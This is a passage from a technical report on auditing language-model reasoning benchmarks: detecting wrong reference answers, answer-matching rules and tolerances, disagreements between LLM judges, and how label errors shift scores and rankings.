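The Stanford team tested the idea on nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models for each. For every problem, they estimated how strongly success on it correlated with success on each of the others, then averaged those correlations. Reviewers then inspected the 50 most suspicious problems in each benchmark. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals for the medical questions and a native Thai speaker for a set of Thai exams.

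On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged problems (42 of 50) were faulty. The share was lower on the other benchmarks. The 42 faulty problems include some with ambiguous questions or marking faults, as well as some with wrong reference answers. One GSM8K problem had a correct reference answer of 7 dollars, but the marking program rejected "$7.00". In the Thai exams, OCR had turned a seven into a three in the option that should have been correct.

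Marking faults can be so common that a random selection of problems would include many. Truong and colleagues found that about 30% of the first 100 GSM8K problems were faulty, nearly all because of the marking program. The method therefore improves on random selection by less than its raw success rate suggests. But it did help a reviewer find 16 faulty GSM8K problems that an earlier revision had missed.

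### Fitting a curve to each problem

Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams taken by people, gives a more detailed version of this check. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, model the chance that a model's answer matches the reference answer as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The model's ability is θ, the problem's difficulty is b, and a controls how steeply the curve changes. The chance starts at c for very weak models and approaches d for very strong ones.

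A strong enough model will find the answer to a sound problem, so d should be close to 1, but it should be close to 0 if the reference answer is wrong. Land and Bikel first estimate each model's ability from problems that rank the models in the usual order. They then fit two curves to every problem, one with d = 1 and one with d = 0, and compare how well each matches the marks.

For Problem B in the table, a curve that must rise to 1 can fit the marks little better than a flat line that gives all ten models a 20% chance of being marked correct. A curve that must fall to 0 can give the five weaker models a 40% chance and the five stronger ones almost none. Averaged over the models, the log probability of the actual marks is −0.50 under the flat curve and −0.34 under the falling one. The difference is +0.16, and a positive difference means the reference answer is suspect.

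Land and Bikel applied this to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using 114 models. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong reference answers, not counting items classed as matters of opinion. GPT-5.4, rather than people, classified the items after reading strong models' arguments on both sides. In one example from MATH, the problem is to find the determinant of 7 times a matrix whose determinant is −1. Some models chose the reference answer, −49, which is right for a 2 × 2 matrix, while others chose −7ⁿ, which is right for any n × n matrix.

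Most of the items also differed from textbook problems in that they asked which of several responses was better, and some reference answers came from human preferences or rules about style. Only 32 of the 874 items the method flagged came from the multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH or from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts. The 95% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a benchmark such as SciBench.

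Six of the 32 were from GPQA Diamond. Land and Bikel counted all six as false alarms because they assumed every reference answer in that benchmark was right. They think the strong models had settled on a tempting wrong option while weaker models guessed almost at random. That pattern produces the same marks as a wrong reference answer, so someone who knows the subject has to look at the question.

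A much simpler method did almost as well. Ranking items by how often the ten best models disagreed with the reference answer gave a precision of 91.5% in the top 200. The advantage of curve fitting also depends on having many models, as the precision in the top 100 shows:

| Number of models | Curve fitting | Disagreement among the ten best | Lead of curve fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% | 9 points |
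| 57 | 97% | 88% | 9 points |
| 29 | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| 15 | 85% | 85% | less than 1 point |
| 7 | 71% | 75% | −4 points |

With only a handful of models, a builder gains little from the extra mathematics. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, also warn that benchmark data often differ from the human test results these methods were designed for. An exam may have thousands of candidates with varied backgrounds, whereas a benchmark may have results from fewer than 100 models, many of them closely related. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

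Curve fitting also needs models to differ in their results on an item. Land and Bikel had to drop 27 items on which every general-purpose model disagreed with the reference answer, because identical marks can't be used to estimate how success changes with ability. A search for items on which all models dispute the reference answer would find these first, so the two methods work best together.

### Shared mistakes

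Agreement among twelve models is weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent sources, because the models learn from much of the same text, and some share a developer or are versions of the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question choose the same wrong option. Across 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. In a separate set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

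Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. An auditor who treated their answers as independent votes would be counting nearly the same evidence twice. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by leaving out models whose marks were too similar.

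Some of these shared "errors" may be right answers. Kim and colleagues used the reference answers to decide which models were wrong, so if a reference answer is faulty, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake. This affects accurate models most. If 3% of the reference answers are faulty, they could account for nearly a third of the errors of a model that scores 90%, but only about 6% of the errors of one that scores 50%. Faulty reference answers could therefore explain part of why more accurate models agree more often when they are marked wrong.

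How often two models give the same wrong answer varies greatly from pair to pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared repeated attempts at GPQA Diamond questions. Among pairs of attempts where at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair of models and 2.1% for another. If the second pair agrees on an answer that differs from the reference, that is much stronger evidence of a faulty question than the same agreement from the first pair.

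Shared mistakes weaken an audit more when the benchmark is hard for the models. Suppose 30 of 1,000 problems have wrong reference answers, and the models all disagree with the reference answer on 12 of them. If the models also share a wrong answer on 0.1% of the 970 sound problems, that adds about one false alarm, and 92% of the flagged problems have wrong reference answers. If they share a wrong answer on 5% of the sound problems, there are about 48 false alarms, and only 20% of the flagged problems have wrong reference answers.

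MMLU seems to be close to the easy case. Yue and Vance had at most six false alarms in over 5,300 questions, or about 0.1%, even though their models came from only three companies. Their result is good evidence that unanimous disputes are reliable on questions that current models find easy, but much weaker evidence that they are reliable on research-level problems.

### Majority voting as a filter

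Taking the majority answer does not remove mistakes that the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the majority often chose a different answer.

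Some developers use voting to discard doubtful problems instead of sending them to experts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *P1-VL*, started with 13,432 physics problems from olympiads and textbooks and ended with 8,033, about 60%. These were for training a model, not for a benchmark. Five steps produced the final set:

- People corrected OCR errors against the original PDFs.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o each extracted the answer from the problem and its printed solution, and the team discarded problems on which no two models agreed.
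- The team removed proofs, drawing tasks and other problems without an answer that a program could check.
- Gemini removed problems that referred to a missing figure.
- Claude made a final consistency check, and experts corrected selected problems.

The models voted on what the printed solution contained, not on how to solve the problem, so the vote can catch a model that copies the wrong number from a page but not a mistake in the book. If the printed solution to SciBench's impossible probability problem ended in 0.9, all three models would probably extract 0.9, and the problem would pass.

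Before training, the team also had a Qwen model attempt every problem 72 times. If the model never solved a problem, Gemini checked whether the problem was complete and matched its figure, and rewrote unclear wording. The team dropped problems that Gemini could not repair and those the Qwen model solved more than 70% of the time.

Discarding doubtful problems makes more sense for training than for testing. A developer with thousands of training problems can lose some sound ones without much harm, and a wrong reference answer would reward the model for a mistake. In a benchmark, the problems on which models disagree include many of the hardest, so removing them without review would eliminate some errors but also make the test easier.

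### Errors that no model disputes

An audit that checks only the questions where models disagree with the reference answer cannot find a wrong answer that the models also give. Models may make the same mistake as the question's author or have learned it from the same textbook. A model trained on the benchmark may have memorised the reference answer.

Land and Bikel found a possible case of this in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, which scores other models' responses during training. On preference questions whose reference answers looked wrong, it agreed with those answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. If auditors flagged an answer only when every model disagreed with it, one such model could keep them from finding most of the errors.

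Checking only disputed problems also biases scores upward. Correcting a reference answer that models reject changes their scores on that problem from zero to one, but models that matched a wrong reference answer keep their mark because nobody checks the problem.

To find these errors, auditors also need to check a random sample of the undisputed problems. Nananukul and Kejriwal audited 60 of the 1,448 medical questions that all twelve models had answered correctly and found no faults. This suggests that errors are much rarer among these questions than among those every model missed, but with a sample of only 60, the error rate could still be almost 5%, or about 70 of the 1,448 questions. The auditor was itself a language model, so it would be better to have people who know the subject solve the sampled questions without seeing the reference answers. This would take them far fewer hours than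 solving the whole benchmark.

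## Deciding whether a model's answer matches

Even when a problem is sound and its reference answer is correct, a model's answer can be marked wrongly if the marking program misreads it or doesn't recognise that it is equivalent to the reference answer. The program normally extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form, and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference answer.

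### Extracting and standardising the answer

SciBench's prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a LaTeX box, so the scoring program first has to find that box. In September 2025, KelvinDo183 submitted code for running SciBench in an open-source evaluation tool (*add scibench(math) task*). As submitted, the code took the first box in the response that contained a plain number. If a model boxed a numerical intermediate result before its final answer, the program would mark the intermediate result. Taking the last box would usually avoid this.

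Standardising means removing differences that don't matter, such as commas in large numbers. KelvinDo183's code had a function that removed commas and replaced the typographic minus sign (−) with an ordinary hyphen. But the code applied this function only after discarding every box that didn't already contain a plain number. An answer of 1,310 would therefore score 0 even if the reference answer was 1310.

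### Comparing text, numbers and algebra

The simplest test of equivalence is whether the two answers contain the same characters, but the same mathematical answer can be written in many ways. For an Omni-MATH problem that asks for the height of a conical flask, GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6, and the reference answer is 1/2 + √93/6. These are the same number, but a character comparison would mark GPT-5's answer wrong.

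Ballon and colleagues report that Omni-Judge, the benchmark's own judge, marked GPT-5's answer wrong. A conventional program could easily have matched it to the reference answer, either by computing both expressions as decimals (about 2.107) or by subtracting one from the other with algebra software and getting exactly zero.

Algebra software also has to compare different kinds of objects in different ways. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a moving particle whose path has the reference answer y = (2/3)x − 20/3. The model answered x = (3/2)y + 10, which is the same line. Subtracting the right-hand sides doesn't give zero, because one is in terms of x and the other in terms of y. The program has to move all the terms in each equation to one side and test whether one equation is a multiple of the other.

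| Reference answer | Model's answer | Same text? | Within 5%? | Equal by algebra? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 + √93/6 | (3 + √93)/6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6.07 | 6.1 | No | Yes | No |
| 70 | 72 | No | Yes | No |
| y = (2/3)x − 20/3 | x = (3/2)y + 10 | No | Does not apply | Only after rearranging |
| NaCl | sodium chloride | No | Does not apply | No |

Every answer in the table should be marked correct except 72, which is wrong if the problem asks for an exact whole number. None of the three tests grades all five answers correctly. A judge could in principle grade them all correctly, because it can read the problem and recognise that NaCl is sodium chloride, but it can also make mistakes that a program would not.

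### What a tolerance accepts

SciBench's 5% rule is one case of a relative-tolerance rule, which accepts a model's answer x when

|x − r| ≤ t|r|.

A tolerance of 5% is reasonable for a measured quantity, but it can accept wrong answers when the reference answer is an exact integer. If the reference answer is 11, the tolerance allows an error of 0.55, so 11 is the only integer accepted. From 20 upwards, neighbouring integers are accepted too. The AIME problem about number bases has the answer 70, and a 5% tolerance would accept every integer from 67 to 73.

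If AIME's reference answers were spread evenly from 0 to 999, a 5% tolerance would raise the chance that a random guess is marked correct from 0.1% to nearly 5%. A benchmark that contains both counts and measurements therefore needs a separate rule for each.

The rule is too strict when r = 0, because the allowed error is t × 0 = 0 and only an exact zero passes. Computer arithmetic often produces something like 10⁻¹⁶ where the exact answer is zero, and the rule would reject it. The usual remedy is to add a fixed allowance s and accept x when |x − r| ≤ max(t|r|, s). The builder has to choose s for each problem, because an error of 0.001 may be negligible in metres but enormous in coulombs.

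A percentage tolerance can also be stricter in one unit than in another. A temperature of 27 °C is about 300 K. If the reference answer is in kelvin, a 5% tolerance accepts answers from 285 to 315 K, a range of 30 degrees. If it is in Celsius, the range is only 2.7 degrees, from 25.65 to 28.35 °C.

Two programs with a 5% tolerance may accept different answers. KelvinDo183's code uses a standard Python function, isclose, which takes 5% of the model's answer or the reference answer, whichever is larger, instead of always using the reference answer. For SciBench's coffee problem, where the reference answer is 6.07 minutes, this raises the upper limit from 6.37 to 6.39 minutes.

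### Powers of ten as units

One SciBench problem gives the eccentricity (0.967) and period (76 years) of Halley's comet and asks for its minimum distance from the Sun. The answer is 8.8 × 10¹⁰ m. Because Wang and colleagues treat a power of ten as part of the unit, they store this as 8.8 with the unit 10¹⁰ m.

This only works if the model is given the unit. According to SciBench's prompt, the problem will specify it, but the comet problem, as printed in the paper, doesn't mention one. KelvinDo183's program adds a sentence to the question that begins "The unit of the answer is", so a model would receive the comet problem with its unit, 10¹⁰ m.

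When a question supplies the power of ten, it no longer tests whether the model can find the order of magnitude. Suppose a model correctly calculates 8.86 × 10⁷ km but forgets to convert kilometres to metres. Its answer is a thousand times too small, but because the question supplies the 10¹⁰, the model can write 8.86 and get the mark. Guessing also becomes easier, since a random number between 1 and 10 has about a 10% chance of falling in the accepted range, 8.36 to 9.24.

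The unit can also help a model catch a mistake. If its calculation gives 10⁷ and the question specifies 10¹⁰, the mismatch indicates an error. Scientists often check whether the size of an answer is plausible, but here the question already gives the expected size.

A model that writes out the whole answer does worse. KelvinDo183's program would discard 8.86 × 10¹⁰ because it isn't a plain number. It would compare 88600000000 with 8.8 and reject it. The code includes functions that multiply a number by its power of ten, but an automated review found that nothing used them.

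Storing the full value would be simpler. Standard floating-point numbers go up to about 10³⁰⁸, far beyond most textbook answers, and a relative tolerance works equally well at any scale. The prompt would have to ask for scientific notation instead of three decimal places, and the program would have to read it.

### MathArena's parser and second check

MathArena checks answers with a parser, a judge and human reviewers. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a parser that uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to extract the model's answer and compare it with the reference answer. If the parser finds a formatting error, MathArena prompts the model to restate the answer in the expected format. A judge then marks the answer, and people review every case where the judge and the parser disagree.

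They disagree on fewer than 1% of answers. MathArena runs each model four times, so a 30-problem AIME paper produces 120 answers per model. At that rate, reviewers would need to check about one answer per model, which makes human review practical.

The rate is low partly because AIME answers are integers, which are easy to extract and compare, and because the team left out HMMT problems that required a proof or a construction. The review can't catch an error that the parser and the judge both make. Shared errors are less likely than with two judges, because a program and a language model tend to fail for different reasons.

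Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, doesn't publish its answers, so the team started without reference answers. They submit the models' answers to the site by hand, and the site checks whether they are correct.

### Two judges on the same answers

Ballon and colleagues had five models answer the 4,181 Omni-MATH problems that suited final-answer marking. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini then marked the same answers.

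| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.43% | 89.93% | 6.50 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.99% | 86.87% | −0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 83.47% | 84.53% | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.45% | 82.95% | 5.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.93% | 79.29% | 4.36 |

When Omni-Judge marked the answers, Kimi came first and Gemini third, almost tied with GPT-5. When GPT-5 mini marked them, Gemini came first, three points ahead of Kimi. Both judges marked the same answers, so the change in ranking came entirely from the marking.

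Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases where Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed about GPT-5's answers, to find out which judge was right. Fourteen involved a faulty problem or reference answer. Excluding those, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements. The detailed counts imply that Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of 84 cases and GPT-5 mini in the other three. Omni-Judge's most common mistake was misjudging whether two answers were equivalent.

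The 96.4% covers only answers on which the two judges disagreed, and they agreed on most. If 81 of every 100 disagreements were Omni-Judge's mistakes, it made about 274 mistakes across all 338 disagreements, or 6.5% of GPT-5's 4,181 answers. This excludes any answers that both judges marked wrongly.

Omni-Judge was too strict on some answers and too lenient on others. The two scores for GPT-5 differ by about 44 answers, but the judges disagreed on 338. So Omni-Judge must have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. If GPT-5 mini's marks are correct, Omni-Judge rejected about 5% of the right answers and accepted about 23% of the wrong ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so GPT-5's score barely changed.

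For other models, the errors didn't cancel, particularly on difficult problems. On the hardest quarter of the set, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but scored Kimi 3.9 points higher. *Beyond Benchmarks* argues that this sort of bias is more harmful than random error for comparing models. Bias can put the wrong model first, whereas random errors that affect all models alike don't change the expected ranking.

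It isn't clear why Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude lost so much more than the other two. One possible cause is Omni-Judge's limit of 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) on input and output, which could be a problem for models that write long solutions. The paper does not test this explanation.

On these 4,181 problems, the mathematicians checked only disagreements about GPT-5's answers. GPT-5 mini comes from the same company, so it might be better at following answers in GPT-5's style, and its error rate on Gemini's answers could be higher. Still, a shared style seems unlikely to explain all of a margin as large as 81 to 3. On the problems tagged as unsuitable for ordinary marking, the mathematicians checked disagreements about all five models, and Omni-Judge was also wrong far more often, in 64.8% of cases against 6.8% for GPT-5 mini.

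One weakness of GPT-5 mini came from its instructions to always treat the reference answer as correct. It rejected GPT-5's complete answer to the problem about mn − 1 because the reference answer was incomplete. Nine of GPT-5 mini's 12 wrong marks in the sample involved a fault in the dataset.

### A sum and its shorter formula

One disagreement shows how much mathematics a judge may need. The problem takes the numbers 1 to n in any order, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, and asks for the smallest possible value of

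min(a₁, 1) + min(a₂, 3) + … + min(aₙ, 2n − 1).

The best choice is descending order, so that aᵢ = n + 1 − i. The reference answer stops there and gives the minimum as a sum,

S = Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1), with i running from 1 to n.

GPT-5 simplified this to ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to the nearest integer. Small cases suggest that the two answers are equal, although they look different. When n = 4, the terms of the sum are 1, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 7, and 4 × 5/3 is about 6.67, which rounds up to 7. When n = 5, the terms are 1, 3, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, and 5 × 6/3 is exactly 10.

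To prove it in general, split the sum into two parts. The term 2i − 1 is no larger than n + 1 − i as long as 3i ≤ n + 2. Let m be the number of terms for which this holds, which is (n + 2)/3 rounded down. These terms are the first m odd numbers, and they add up to m². The remaining terms count down from n − m to 1, so

S = m² + (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2.

The value of m depends on the remainder when n is divided by 3, which leaves three cases:

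| n | m | S | n(n + 1)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3q | q | 3q² + q | 3q² + q |
| 3q + 1 | q + 1 | 3q² + 3q + 1 | 3q² + 3q + 2/3 |
| 3q + 2 | q + 1 | 3q² + 5q + 2 | 3q² + 5q + 2 |

In the first and third cases, the formula already gives an integer equal to S. In the second, rounding up adds the missing 1/3. GPT-5's answer is therefore correct for every n.

Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because one expression rounds up and the other doesn't. GPT-5 mini accepted it, helped by the working in GPT-5's response, which led from the sum to the shorter formula. A judge given only the final formula would have had to derive the connection itself.

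A program could compare the two expressions for every n from 1 to 100. A wrong formula would be very unlikely to pass, although passing wouldn't prove that the expressions are always equal. The program would have to be restricted to positive integers, since the sum has no meaning for n = 2.5.

### Strict and lenient marking

When strict marking rules make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers rather than accept wrong ones, as Truong and colleagues found with GSM8K's marking program. A rule that rejects "$7.00" when the reference answer is 7 will rarely accept 8.

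VerifyBench measures how often language models used as judges accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Li and colleagues collected about 4,000 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and had one model, QwQ-32B, answer them. Two people labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, and a third reviewed the labels. The researchers then compared many judges' decisions with these labels. They describe fixed rules as brittle but did not measure how often such rules make mistakes.

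Some of the judges were small models trained specially for marking, and others were general-purpose models. These are the shares of correct answers that one of each kind rejected when it could read the whole solution and write a long reply:

| Subject | xVerify-8B-I (trained for marking) | Qwen3-14B (general-purpose) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Physics | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| Chemistry | 3.5% | 4.1% |
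| Biology | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| All | 14.5% | 6.3% |

The two judges had similar overall accuracy, 90.06% for xVerify and 91.11% for Qwen. But xVerify rejected more than twice as many correct answers as Qwen did, including nearly half of the correct answers in mathematics. Mathematics may be the hardest subject because many of its answers are expressions that can be written in different forms.

The paper doesn't give the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted, but we can estimate it for mathematics from the other figures, which are consistent with 362 correct answers out of roughly 1,000. By this estimate, xVerify accepted about 4% of the wrong answers and Qwen about 12%. Special training doesn't necessarily make a judge strict. General-verifier, which was also trained for marking, rejected only 11.9% of the correct answers but accepted about 42% of the wrong ones.

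Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. For another general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, the paper reports an accuracy of about 78% in mathematics whether replies were limited to 8 tokens or could run to about 4,000. But the share of correct answers it rejected rose from 8% with short replies to 52% with long ones, which would be a surprisingly large change for such a small adjustment. In physics, the reported accuracy is the same in both settings while the rejection rate again changes sharply, so an error in one of the paper's tables is a likely explanation.

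These rates probably overstate the problem for most benchmarks, because Li and colleagues designed VerifyBench to expose judges' weaknesses and mostly tested judges much smaller than today's leading models. Judges also do better when the decision is simple. BrokenArXiv asks models to prove false statements, and its judge only has to decide whether the response attempts a proof. MathArena's team found this judge almost perfectly accurate.

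Li and colleagues suggest using a lenient general-purpose model as a first filter and a strict trained judge to check the answers that pass. This would reduce the number of wrong answers accepted, but a correct answer would be rejected if either judge rejected it. With Qwen3-14B and xVerify-8B-I, the combination would reject at least 44% of the correct mathematics answers, because xVerify rejects that many by itself. MathArena avoids this by sending disagreements to people, but their work grows with the number of disagreements. If the judges disagreed as often as Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini do, reviewers would have to read about 8% of the answers instead of fewer than 1%.

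## What remaining errors do to scores and rankings

Even careful checking leaves some faulty problems in a benchmark. These can make a score an inaccurate measure of how many problems a model can solve, but the better of two models may still score higher.

### From true accuracy to the observed score

Let e be the share of problems that are faulty, a the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and g the chance that its answer to a faulty problem matches the reference answer. The sound problems contribute (1 − e)a to the score and the faulty ones contribute eg, so the observed accuracy is

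A = (1 − e)a + eg.

Suppose 10% of the problems are faulty, and a model solves 95% of the sound ones and matches the reference answer on 2% of the faulty ones. Its score is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.857, or 85.7%. Even a model that solved every sound problem would score only 90.2% if it matched faulty answers at the same rate.

The value of g depends on the fault and the answer format. It is close to zero when the reference answer is a wrong twelve-digit number, and higher when the answer is one of four options or when a model can guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous problem. A model that has memorised the wrong reference answers could have a g close to 1.

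Anyone who knows e and g can calculate a = (A − eg)/(1 − e), but the result is sensitive to e. If the model above scored 85.7% and only 5% of the problems were faulty, its accuracy on the sound ones would be about 90% rather than 95%. Estimates of e can be off by much more than that, as they were for FrontierMath.

Faulty problems also account for more of a model's failures as models improve. With e at 10% and g at 2%, the shares are:

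| Accuracy on sound problems | Observed score | Failures due to faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.2% | 18% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 35% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 69% |
| 99% | 89.3% | 92% |

A model that improves from 95% to 99% on the sound problems makes a fifth as many real mistakes, but its score rises by only 3.6 points.

### Real failures among the faulty problems

When scores on a benchmark level off at around 95%, researchers often attribute the remaining failures to faulty problems and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, using samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They inspected every question that at least one of several leading models had missed, removed the badly written ones and corrected wrong reference answers. They call the revised sets "platinum" benchmarks, meaning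 that a perfect score should be possible.

The assumption that faulty questions cause the remaining errors was mostly right for SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. Models averaged 18.8 errors on the original 300 questions and 4.3 on the 273 left after the faulty ones were removed, so faulty questions had caused 77% of the errors. For GSM8K, the average fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half the errors were the models' own mistakes. One of the 26 questions removed from GSM8K describes ten stalls of cows and then divides some new cows among "the twenty stalls".

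Cleaning also exposed a model mistake that the faulty questions had helped to hide. In one problem, a school has 67 classrooms of 66 students, and each bus has 6 seats. The 4,422 students fill exactly 737 buses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the division correctly, then rounded up to 738 because there cannot be a fraction of a bus. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this error 20% of the time. The models in the study date from January 2025 or earlier, so these failures are weak evidence about current models. But a developer who had dismissed a model's 5% error rate on GSM8K as noise would have had no reason to look for them.

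### When two models keep their order

For two models, the difference in observed accuracy is

A₁ − A₂ = (1 − e)(a₁ − a₂) + e(g₁ − g₂).

If two models match faulty reference answers equally often, the faulty problems add nothing to the gap between their scores. The gap is smaller than it would be with correct reference answers, but the better model still ranks higher. The order reverses only if the worse model's advantage on the faulty problems outweighs the better model's lead on the rest.

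Suppose one model solves 95% of the sound problems and another solves 93%. If 10% of all problems are faulty, the second model must score more than 18 percentage points higher than the first on the faulty problems to rank above it. If 42% are faulty, as in the original FrontierMath, a 3-point advantage on them is enough.

*Beyond Benchmarks* argues that noise that favours no model preserves the expected ranking, as long as the measure does better than chance. But the noise also narrows the gaps between scores, so it takes more problems to tell two models apart. The paper also says that accuracy matters much more for claims about a model's absolute performance.

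*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a similar result for classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions. If each reference label is right with probability q, independently of the classifiers' own errors, a true accuracy gap of ε becomes an expected gap of (2q − 1)ε. With 10% of labels wrong, a 5-point gap shrinks to 4 points. On final-answer problems where nobody matches a wrong reference answer, it would shrink only to 4.5 points. The gap shrinks more on yes-or-no questions because, when two classifiers disagree, a wrong label gives the mark to the one that is wrong instead of the one that is right.

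They conclude that builders who want to rank classifiers should collect one label each for many items rather than several labels each for fewer. For example, if three annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, which widens the expected gap between classifiers' scores by 32%. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items cuts the sampling error by a factor of √3, which helps as much as widening the gap by 73%. But the advice doesn't apply when the items themselves are expensive. A builder with ten textbooks or a few olympiad papers can't easily triple the number of problems, so checking the existing ones is often the better use of time.

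The order can also reverse if label errors fall mainly on the problems that only the better model solves. Suppose it solves 10% of the problems that the worse model misses, as a share of the whole set, and the worse model solves another 8% that it misses. If the labels are right for 85% of the 10% and 95% of the 8%, Dorner and Hardt's formula gives an expected gap of

(2 × 0.85 − 1) × 10 − (2 × 0.95 − 1) × 8 = −0.2 points,

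which puts the worse model slightly ahead. They consider this kind of pattern unusual. It may be more common in reasoning benchmarks, because the hardest problems are the ones that only the best models solve and probably also the ones whose authors make the most mistakes.

Marking and test conditions can also favour one model. Kimi ranked above Gemini when Omni-Judge marked the answers, but Gemini ranked first when GPT-5 mini marked answers to the same problems. On Project Euler, MathArena at first allowed every model 20 tool calls per problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that increasing the limit to 200 raised DeepSeek-v3.2's score from 25% to 50% but made less difference to closed models.

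### Evidence from image classifiers

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports wrong labels in ten widely used test sets, at an average rate of at least 3.3%. Correcting the labels in ImageNet left the ranking of 34 classifiers largely unchanged. On the mislabelled images alone, however, correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

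Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes, which in the formula's terms means that the models with the highest scores also had the highest g. But the way the researchers chose the images may exaggerate the reversal. They used ResNet-50's predictions to find suspect labels, and counted a label as correctable only if most reviewers preferred the alternative this method produced. That favours ResNet-50, which came second on the corrected labels, and probably also the closely related ResNet-18.

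In one image-classification study, researchers randomly removed correctly labelled images until the share of wrong labels had risen from 2.9% to about 9%. At that point ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, although ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones. Keeping only the questions that models fail removes sound questions much faster than faulty ones, so it can raise a benchmark's error rate enough to rank the weaker model higher.

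Moritz Hardt's research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems is more optimistic about rankings. Its *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes noisy labels as "not a problem for reliable benchmarking". It also reports an experiment with ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet only in size and number of classes. The group selected ImageNot's images from a noisy web crawl by their captions, with no human curation. Popular image classifiers still ranked in the same order on both datasets.

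Hardt does not extend this optimism to language models. In an essay for the same institute, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he points out that developers of language models choose their own training data, so a weaker model may simply have been trained better for the test. The ImageNot experiment avoided this problem by training every classifier from scratch on the same images. He also says that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the best ones. Quanta Magazine's interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

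The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Northcutt and colleagues also found stable rankings when errors were rare, and Dorner and Hardt identified conditions under which rankings reverse. The open question for reasoning benchmarks is how common those conditions are, which the image experiments can't show.

### Humanity's Last Exam before and after revision

HLE-Verified gives more direct evidence. Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after revision, with five attempts at each. Their detailed results cover seven of the models and include separate scores for the questions whose wording or reference answer they had changed:

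| Model | All, before | All, after | Revised, before | Revised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

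The paper summarises the gains as 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the faulty questions, although DeepSeek's overall gain was 11.5. The revision broke a tie but otherwise left the ranking on the full set unchanged. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first, which cut Gemini's overall lead over it from 7.1 points to 4.9.

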